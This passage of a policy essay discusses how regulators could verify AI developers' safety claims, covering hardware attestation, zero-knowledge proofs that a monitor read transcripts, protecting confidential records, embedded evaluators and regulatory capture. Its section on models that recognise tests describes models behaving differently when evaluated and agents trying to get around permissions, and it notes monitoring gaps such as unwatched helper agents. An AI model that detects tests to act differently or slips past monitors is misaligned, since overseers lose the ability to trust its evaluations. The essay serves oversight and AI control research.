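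The slowdown from this protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, a loss of just under 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. The largest models run across many chips, so this test is only a rough guide to the slowdown a leading developer would see.

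With attestation, the supervisor trusts the chip maker instead of the AI firm, and someone must inspect the software that runs inside the protected environment. The hashes should also cover the model's standing instructions and safety filters, because the same weights can behave very differently without them. A valid attestation from one machine is not evidence about another that never sent one, so the node would have to match attestations to the full list of chips, which again requires an outside count.

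### Models that recognise a test

A supervisor may test the right model and still get misleading results. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made its cars behave differently under test. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, so the results may mislead the company as well as the supervisor.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That year Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases, so recognition seems to affect behaviour at least sometimes. Models have become much more capable since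 then, and in August 2026 Anthropic still listed undetected test recognition among the limitations of its risk report.

The EU has the power to switch off a provider's logging during an evaluation, which can keep the questions from the company, but the model still receives them and may detect that it is being tested. Realistic tests should help more, particularly if evaluators build them from real tasks with the original files and tools. Evaluators can never be sure they have removed every clue, though, since a model may detect something that no person would.

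The nearest equivalent to Volkswagen's road test is to compare a model's test runs with its ordinary work. If a model tries to get around its permissions in 1 of 10,000 test runs but in 20 of 10,000 ordinary runs of similar difficulty, the tests are unrepresentative in some way, whether or not the model ever wrote that it had noticed a test. A node with access to a sealed list of runs could draw the sample of ordinary runs itself.

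A clean sample of ordinary work is weaker evidence, because ordinary work rarely gives the model an opportunity to do something dangerous. If inspectors found no misbehaviour in 10,000 randomly chosen runs, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.03%. At a firm with 1,048,576 runs a week, there could still be up to about 314 bad runs every week. The inspectors would also know almost nothing about how the model would act in a situation that had not yet come up.

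## How evidence can be checked without exposing secrets

Somebody has to read transcripts to compare a model's tests with its ordinary work, and those transcripts contain information that companies and their users have good reason to keep private. AI firms could fairly object that a verifier node would make this information easier to steal.

Suppose a node served five leading developers. It might hold their model weights, details of the gaps in their monitoring, and logs of what users typed. A thief who copied the weights would have the model itself and could retrain it to drop its safeguards. The developer couldn't cancel the stolen copy the way it can change a stolen password. An attacker could use the monitoring details to find agents nobody watches, and the logs could expose users' illnesses or business plans. One break-in could compromise all five developers, including those with excellent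 security of their own, and they would bear much of the damage even though they couldn't have prevented it.

### The breach at the US bank regulator

Something similar has already happened at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 US banks with over $16 trillion in assets (Sagalow, 2025). Hackers got into its email through an administrator's account. They could read roughly 150,000 emails from about 103 accounts between May 2023 and early 2025 (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). The OCC learned of the breach only when Microsoft warned it on 11 February 2025.

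Banks regularly give the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses. Some also pass on National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg et al., 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Citigroup, which was under tighter oversight because of an OCC order, kept sending it. OCC examiners working inside the banks kept their access.

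The banks were also angry about how long the OCC took to inform them. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC said there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. It wrote to bank chief executives on 14 April, after some banks had learned the extent of the breach from the press. In a joint letter to the Treasury, SIFMA (2025) and three other trade groups pointed out that the OCC gives banks 36 hours to report their own incidents. They called federal agencies' systems "concentrated repositories of sensitive information" and asked that the most sensitive data stay on the banks' own computers.

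The pause in sharing is as worrying as the theft, because a node's standing access works only while firms keep sending records. A law that creates a node should therefore specify what firms must still send after a breach. Cryptographic commitments would be a good minimum. These are hashes of records combined with secret random numbers, and they reveal almost nothing about the records, even to a thief who controls the node.

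The simplest way to protect secrets is not to collect them. Under a two-level feed, the node holds no weights or transcripts, so it cannot leak them. The daily list of agent runs can still be sensitive, because it could show a competitor that a new internal model exists and how many chip-hours it uses. The supervisor also needs some way to check the records that stay with the firm.

### A zero-knowledge proof of one credit score

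A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) add that an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and that no prover can convince it of a false one.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply the method to a bank that scores borrowers with a secret AI model. An auditor wants to know whether a score really came from the approved model. The audit works roughly as follows:

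1. Software rewrites the model as a circuit, which is a long list of additions and multiplications.
2. The bank hands over a hash of the circuit and the weights, which fixes the model. A Merkle root fixes the set of inputs that the regulator has approved.
3. The bank computes a score and produces a proof that the fixed model gives this score for an input from the approved set.
4. The auditor checks the proof with a verification key that the bank has shared.

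In symbols, the bank proves that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is the circuit, x is the information both sides can see, such as the hashes, and y is the public result. The secret w includes the weights. The auditor learns that the equation holds, but does not learn w.

The proof can be short because the bank encodes the whole calculation as a polynomial. Two different polynomials agree at relatively few points, so checking a few random points is very likely to expose a false calculation.

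Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the time and size of proofs on an Apple workstation. For a small neural network with about 7,800 parameters, generating a proof took 0.74 seconds, roughly 110,000 times as long as computing the score. Checking it took 0.15 seconds, and the proof was 21 kilobytes. Proofs for image models with 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds, because the software padded every circuit to the same size.

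A bank could save time by proving only a random sample of its scores and sealing the rest in a hash chain, but the auditor would then have proof only for the sampled scores. For an even simpler model, proving 1% of the scores cut the average time per score from about 600 milliseconds to 5.7.

The circuit uses whole numbers, so the proof applies to a rounded copy of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error at up to 0.1%, which could matter to a borrower at the cut-off for a loan.

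A larger problem is the "deployment integrity gap". The proof covers only the model whose hash the bank handed over, so the bank could use a different model for its customers. To rule this out, the auditor needs other evidence, such as an attestation from the machines that serve customers or a sealed record of every input and output.

### Proving that a monitor read a transcript

A supervisor could use the same method to check part of an AI firm's claim that it monitored every agent run. The firm would use hashes to commit to the monitor's weights and the transcript. It would then prove that this monitor, given this transcript, produced the verdict in the log. In principle, the supervisor would see neither the weights nor the transcript.

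A monitor is usually a large language model, and its size makes zero-knowledge proofs difficult. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September review of 20 ways to govern AI models in use, rated such proofs for these models as still requiring research, meaning they were roughly 5 to 10 years away. None of the main AI providers offered them.

That estimate already looks pessimistic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a calculation over 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion parameters, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself, a far smaller slowdown than in the credit-score audit. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model.

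Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handled a model with 400.7 billion parameters at about 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. By default, each proof covers a passage of 1,024 tokens and checks only the most likely token that follows. This is too little to verify a long answer, but it would suit a monitor that replies with one word, such as "safe" or "suspicious".

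Suppose a supervisor samples 300 runs a week, each with a transcript of 50,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could produce the proofs in about 38 hours. Proving all 1,048,576 runs in the earlier example would take about 780 chips running all week, compared with the 1,000 that the agents themselves use. It is therefore practical to prove a sample of runs, but probably not all of them.

The firm would have to cut each transcript into about 49 passages, and a monitor that reads them separately could miss misbehaviour that unfolds slowly. The firm would also have to use the provable version of the monitor in its daily work, and that version behaves slightly differently from the original. FlashProve's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

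### Claims that are too large or too vague

Training still involves far too much computation to prove in full. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs of training, needed 131 seconds to prove the calculations it covers for one 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving training on a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware, so a firm could prove only a sample of its training steps.

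Some claims also need a chain of proofs. To show that an answer came from a model trained only on licensed books, a firm would have to link the raw data to the training set, the training set to the weights, and the weights to the answer. Balan and colleagues knew of no complete chain in March 2025, and existing methods could not fully verify how developers extract and process raw data.

Vague claims are a harder problem because faster chips won't help. Nobody can write "our safeguards are adequate" as a list of additions and multiplications, so the supervisor first has to replace it with a narrower claim, such as a 95% refusal rate on a fixed set of requests. Even if the firm proves that claim, its safeguards may still be inadequate.

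### Running the check inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can keep secrets with less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The firm and the supervisor put their data inside, and the hardware attests that it ran the program they agreed on. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite older experiments in which protected calculations took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary ones. They recommend such hardware or sampling for high volumes, and full zero-knowledge proofs for single cases that an auditor may want to check again months later.

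In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor's test and the firm's model run together inside a secure hardware environment. The firm first confirms which program is running there, so it knows the program will release only a score, not the model's weights. The auditor makes the same check before loading its questions, to ensure that the firm can't see them. The hardware then signs the result. In the EU's model evaluations, this could be an alternative to switching off the provider's logging. It would also move most of the computing cost from the regulator to the developer.

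*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) comes even closer to the monitoring claim. A guardrail is software that checks what an agent receives and produces. In the paper's design, a public program containing the guardrail runs inside the protected environment and loads the developer's private agent as a secret input. Every response comes with a signed statement that identifies the program and includes a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. The user can confirm, without seeing how the agent works, that the guardrail processed the response. As with any attestation, the statement does not show that the guardrail would catch a dangerous response.

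The necessary hardware is on sale, but AI providers don't yet offer it with their main models. Ansari reviewed four large providers' documentation from May 2026. Google and Amazon sold protected computing as a general cloud service, but neither extended it to requests sent to AI models through its interface. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option. Ansari judged the method to be two to three years away and attributed the delay to companies' product decisions, not missing technology.

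This finding matters less to a regulator than to an ordinary customer, who can use only what the provider sells. A law could require a developer to set up protected machines for the regulator's tests. Ansari also concluded that none of the 20 methods was adequate against a provider with the resources of a powerful state, though a national regulator would usually face only a company. Still, hardware held by the inspected party has known weaknesses, so a supervisor should not rely on attestation alone.

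### The EU's rules on confidential files

Some secrets must be disclosed when a case becomes formal, because an accused company has the right to see the evidence against it. Suppose the Commission accuses an AI developer of hiding agent runs, and the evidence includes billing records from a cloud provider and server logs from a company the agents broke into. The developer needs this evidence to defend itself, but the other two companies don't want the developer's staff to read their files.

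Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission regulation that took effect in August 2026 cover access to evidence that contains business secrets. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can request the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the Commission's file without those redactions. They must not be employees of the developer or share the file's contents with it, and the Commission can require them to read some documents on its premises. If they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must report it and give assurances that they no longer have the documents.

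In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. The experts also cannot see internal Commission documents.

The Commission can require companies to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and describe what they removed. If they don't, it may treat the information as non-confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret when there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object.

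These rules control whom the Commission shows a document to, but do little to stop a hacker. Article 9 covers only information obtained for formal proceedings, so a node's daily feed would have to rely on the AI Act's general duty of confidentiality or, preferably, on rules written specifically for the feed.

Under the regulation, when a provider shares information in real time through an API, the Commission decides the method and duration, and may first invite the provider to suggest alternatives. This doesn't oblige any provider to supply a permanent feed, but if one agreed to, the Commission could choose a method that leaves the transcripts on the provider's computers.

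### Reading records where they are

After the OCC breach, three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, promised to consider reading highly sensitive documents at the bank or directly on its systems (*Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*, 2026). Bank managers identify the documents they consider highly sensitive, but examiners can still take a copy if they need one for their records. The agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours of establishing which banks it affected.

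SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, wants to go further. Its *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that firms run software that records what examiners view and restricts copying. It also favours summaries and excerpts over complete data, and argues that firms should not share their most sensitive security information, including the results of simulated attacks, outside the company.

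Some of this would work well for AI. An inspector rarely needs to keep a copy of a transcript. She can read it on the firm's computer, compute its hash with a tool she trusts, and compare that hash with the one in the sealed log.

Summaries and firm-selected excerpts are much worse substitutes because they again let the firm choose what examiners see. The supervisor should also keep the record of which documents examiners open, since that record would reveal what they suspect.

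Records that reach the supervisor should go into separate stores with separate passwords, much as Dutch operators keep the gambling regulator's data apart from the tax authority's. The OCC breach offers some support for this. The intruder used one administrator's account to get into about a hundred mailboxes, but the OCC (2025) told banks that outside investigators had found no sign of the intruder moving into its other systems. A node could keep run lists in one store and details of security weaknesses in another, and never send either by email.

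EU data protection law requires authorities to limit the personal data they collect to what they need. To check whether a monitor read every run, the node needs the run numbers and times, but not what users wrote. Inspectors who want to know what the monitor missed will have to read some conversations, and they could do so at the firm, with names removed and a fixed date for deleting their notes. A regulator could also begin with agents that work on the firm's own code, because their transcripts should contain less information about the public.

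### The less a supervisor sees, the more its questions matter

| Method | What a thief could take from the supervisor | What the supervisor must trust | Chance of noticing something unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full records to the node | Almost everything | Its own security | High, if somebody reads them |
| Reading records at the firm | Inspectors' notes and hashes | The firm's systems, partly checked by hashes | High for the records opened |
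| Protected hardware | Signed results | The chip maker and the agreed program | Low |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proofs and hashes | The mathematics and the software | Almost none |

An unexpected discovery can be the most valuable result of an inspection. The Dutch gambling regulator found 31 under-age players in Holland Casino's data because it held the actual records. If the casino had only proved that its records followed the required format, nobody would have noticed those players. METR discovered that Anthropic's monitoring missed calls to helper agents. Even a valid proof that the monitor had read every listed run would not have revealed this if the list left the helpers out.

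Secrecy makes it much more important to ask the right question, but the supervisor doesn't have to think of every question in advance. If the firm has sealed detailed records, the supervisor can request new proofs about them later. For example, a regulator that learned about helper agents in March could ask how many of February's runs had launched one, provided the sealed records had a field for it. Otherwise, the regulator would have to open the transcripts.

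A sensible compromise is for inspectors to use protected checks for most of the sample and read a small part in full. By the earlier sampling formula, inspectors who read 30 randomly chosen transcripts a week would very probably see a problem within a week if it affected 10% of runs, and within ten weeks if it affected 1%, even if nobody had thought to check for it.

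## Who runs the verifier

Whoever reads those 30 transcripts a week has to understand them, keep them secret and be willing to report bad news. The candidates are the regulator's own staff, experts the regulator appoints, an independent evaluator that the AI firm lets in, and an auditor that the firm pays. The last two would be running a verifier node only if the regulator had delegated the job to them, but both already do similar work.

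| Operator | Independence from the firm | Skill | Security | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | High, though open to political pressure | Slow to build | Clearances and legal duties, but an attractive target | High, from taxes or a levy | Can demand records and impose fines |
| Experts the regulator appoints | High if the regulator chooses and pays them | Good, from a small pool | Varies by expert | Moderate, paid per job | Can use the regulator's access, but not punish |
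| Evaluator the firm lets in | Depends on keeping the firm's goodwill | Probably the best at present | Good on the firm's own devices | Often paid by donors | Can publish, within agreed terms |
| Auditor the firm pays | Weakest | Good for routine checks | Set by contract | Paid by the firm | Can only report a failure |

Regulators, independent evaluators and appointed experts can also share the work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. An independent evaluator might devise a test of whether a monitor notices misbehaviour, and an appointed expert might run it. The regulator should judge the result itself, because it would have to defend any penalty in court.

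### The case for a public operator

Stein and colleagues' 2024 paper compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It ranks each by "criticality", which combines how much harm a failure could do, how uncertain the risk is, how hard it is to verify a firm's claims and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market.

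Nuclear cybersecurity suits direct checks by a government agency. A mistake could be catastrophic, so independence matters more than speed, and there are few enough plants for a slow-moving agency to keep up. Private parties do most of the testing for radio devices, because there are too many for an agency to test each one and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in AI tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's internals or expose sensitive information. They would leave audits of company governance, most security audits and simple benchmark tests to private auditors, whom the government would accredit and penalise for poor work. If a verifier node followed this division, public bodies would test internal models and read transcripts. A contractor could do the routine matching of run lists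 to monitoring logs once the regulator had set the rules.

The paper describes what governments do, which may differ from what works. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes was effective, and they assumed that a regime is good if its auditors suit the industry's conditions. They also left open how critical advanced AI is. The summer's break-ins have since made it easier to defend ranking it as highly critical.

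The case for private verifiers is mostly about skill and speed. Stein and colleagues used a $122,000 salary as a proxy for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst's expertise. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, which few governments can match. Private organisations can also hire faster and compete to invent better tests. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required outcomes and firms must buy supervision from licensed private regulators. This would bring in money and talent, but firms could look for the most lenient regulator unless the government watched the licence holders closely.

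### Hundreds of staff

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU could need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, with up to a dozen auditors working on a single threat. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

The estimate is rough. It scales the staff of other American agencies to an AI industry with US revenue of $25 billion, and the industry has grown a lot since 2024. But the number of auditors should depend more on the number of developers and models than on revenue, so multiplying the estimate by the industry's growth would be wrong.

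The bodies that might run a node are smaller or have other duties:

- The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on supervising general-purpose models. It started with about €46.5 million from existing EU budgets.
- The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The government set it up as a research body, without the power to demand access to a model.
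- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

Britain's institute shows that a government can recruit capable people when it makes the effort. But METR, a non-profit evaluator, said in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, several times the American centre's annual allocation.

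A levy could close much of this gap. A regulator that employed 200 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would need $50 million a year, or $10 million from each of five leading developers. American bank and nuclear regulators already get most of their money from the firms they supervise. A levy differs from an auditor's fee because a firm can't withhold it or take its business elsewhere if it dislikes the findings.

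### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In most industries, firms choose and pay their own auditors, and Illinois will require AI developers to do the same each year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much damage this arrangement does and whether a regulator can repair it.

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire environmental auditors. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

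The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
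- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new rules. The false reports were therefore mostly due to the incentives rather than to a few dishonest auditors.

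About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More honest reports would have reduced pollution less if nobody had acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit.

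### Copying the experiment for AI

This is the best evidence on who should choose and pay a verifier, though it comes from checks on chimney emissions and wastewater in one Indian state. Paying verifiers centrally would be the easiest part to apply to AI, using the same levy that funds the regulator.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI agents, and several already work with the developers they would audit. A regulator could still assign auditors itself from an approved list, which would at least prevent a developer from dismissing one for an unwelcome report.

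Repeat checks might work even better for AI. A plant's emissions can change between the audit and the repeat visit, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on that change. If a developer has sealed its logs, a second team can examine the same transcripts. If each report had a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified five reports would have a 33% chance of going undetected (0.8^5), and one who falsified ten would have an 11% chance. These figures assume that two competent teams would reach the same verdict on the same evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

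### Evaluators the firm lets in

Embedded assessments began very small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's monitoring systems. Charnock and colleagues report that this work found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A supervisor who received only logs would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal.

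The assessment at OpenAI in July and August was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to resolve questions about the data. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

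Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then went further and committed the company to host an outside team and give it ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access too. The chief executives of xAI and Microsoft, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, expressed general support.

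Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access from an evaluator's side. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument seems right.

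### What the terms should say

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators. Assessments should be continuous because a company's models and safeguards can change soon after a visit ends.

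They also want a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would say publicly which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the others.

The evaluators would report their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If a serious problem remained unresolved, they would take it to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed too, they could go to the government. Charnock and colleagues admit that this last step may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, since a company that fears a referral may not agree to an assessment.

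Voluntary assessments also put the more open companies at a disadvantage. Evaluators' notes can become evidence in court. A federal judge ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. Developers that admit evaluators take a risk that competitors can avoid by keeping them out. A law requiring every large developer to host evaluators would remove this disadvantage and give the government a right to hear from the evaluators.

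### What has begun since

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

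OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before the assessors publish. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

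Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power and workspace. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

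Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It also can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so a regulator with the power to request documents could ask OpenAI for it.

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the pilots do not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI says the pilots fulfil the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible, but the accord asks for less than Altman had offered.

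A regulator should use these evaluators' skills without depending on the companies' invitations. Two months after Altman's pledge, his company was offering less access than he had promised, and nobody could compel it to offer more. The evaluators also have security problems. In two incidents METR disclosed this year, attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work in a developer's offices, on the developer's devices, reduces this risk.

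### Experts appointed by the European Commission

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out its model evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act. This would let it use outside expertise while keeping control of access and results. Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted in July, set the rules for choosing these experts.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security.

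METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce have all signed agreements with OpenAI. Under the rule on contracts, the Commission would have to weigh those agreements, even unpaid ones, before appointing any of the four. If it treats every agreement as disqualifying, it will exclude most of the people who have seen the inside of a leading developer. But the regulation requires it only to take contracts into account, so it could reasonably distinguish an unpaid access agreement from a consulting fee.

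The test also considers an expert's previous appointments by the Commission. This protects providers as well, because an expert who depends on Commission contracts for income might be reluctant to report that a provider had done nothing wrong.

A provider can submit a reasoned objection to an expert, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert if their independence has come into serious doubt, if their security has lapsed, or if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that they do not meet the legal criteria. The experts' position is much stronger than Transluce's at OpenAI, where the company approves each person.

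The Commission normally finds experts through an open call and can keep a standing list. It can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure. A standing list would be particularly useful for a node, because an official who receives a fail result can't wait months for someone qualified to examine it.

Articles 3 and 4 set no cooling-off period, so they don't stop an expert from taking a job at the evaluated company the month after the appointment ends. The expert must still keep professional secrets. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined.

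### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate. AI supervisors are especially vulnerable because they deal with a few very rich companies, which trained many of the available experts and may employ them next. Unpaid evaluators can be captured too, since an evaluator that loses access to a leading developer loses much of its purpose. Some also sell products. Apollo Research, for example, offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and would have a conflict of interest if a developer it assessed became a major customer.

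A node offers some protection against regulatory capture, since software that compares two lists applies the same rule every week, and the prospect of an industry job can't influence it. But people still write the rules and decide which queries to pursue. A captured regulator could leave hundreds of queries unanswered, or keep using a test that every firm had learned to pass, without ever changing a verdict.

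The regulator should publish how many fails and queries each firm received and how long they took to resolve. It could also borrow Gujarat's repeat checks and have an outside team re-examine a random sample of cases that its staff had closed. Rotating inspectors helps, as with resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but each new inspector has to learn the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because so few people have the right skills. They prefer to disclose and manage conflicts, which seems reasonable for someone who left a company years ago but too lenient for someone who still owns its shares.

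Capture can be political as well. A government might be lenient with a national champion or use the node to harass a company that has criticised it. Fixed rules, published in advance, make both abuses harder to hide. A company that receives an unfair verdict also needs a court that can overturn it.

### Several regulators, one node

A developer that sells its models in Europe, California and New York could end up sending evidence to three nodes in three formats. One shared node would be cheaper, and the regulators could pool their scarce experts. The EU has already made a similar choice by putting the Commission, rather than 27 national authorities, in charge of general-purpose models.

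Sharing a node across legal systems is riskier. A break-in would expose every regulator's records at once. An agency might also see evidence that its own law would not let it demand, and the developer could reasonably challenge that in court. If the node returned a fail, each regulator might wait for another to act.

Regulators could avoid most of these problems by sharing the format and software but running separate copies. The developer would send each of them the same hourly root hash, and they would compare what they received. Each regulator would open only the records its law allowed. They could agree in advance which regulator investigates first, such as the one where the developer has its headquarters, and set a deadline after which the others may step in.

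A small country might not have the staff to run even a copy of the verifier. It could ask a larger regulator abroad to run the checks and send it only the verdicts. It would then have to trust another government instead of the firm, though that government would usually have less reason to lie.

### Foreign firms and a government operator

A Chinese or American developer that sells in Europe might fear that a government-run node would pass its secrets to European competitors or intelligence agencies. It might also expect harsher verdicts than a local company would get.

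A two-level feed eases much of the worry about secrets, because the transcripts stay with the firm. The node could also run on hardware that both sides have inspected. For the most sensitive visits, the firm might have a say over which inspectors come. States must approve the international nuclear inspectors designated to inspect them, partly to protect industrial secrets.

The regulator could address the fear of bias by publishing the node's checking software. A foreign developer could then run the same checks on its own records before sending them. If the records passed on the developer's copy but failed on the node, the developer could show a judge the conflicting results. This works for matching and arithmetic but helps less when an inspector has to decide whether a transcript shows deception, so a mixed panel of experts might review those cases.

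A private operator based in a neutral country could be easier for both sides to accept, but it would still be subject to the laws of the country where it keeps its computers. It would also need the regulator to act on its findings.

The regulator has reasons for distrust too. European inspectors can't enter a data centre in China without the Chinese government's permission, and a cloud provider there may not answer their requests for usage records. In that case, the node would have only what the developer chose to send. The regulator could still make access to its market conditional on better evidence. That threat is strongest against a company that earns a lot in the regulator's market, and very weak against one that releases its model's weights for anyone to download.
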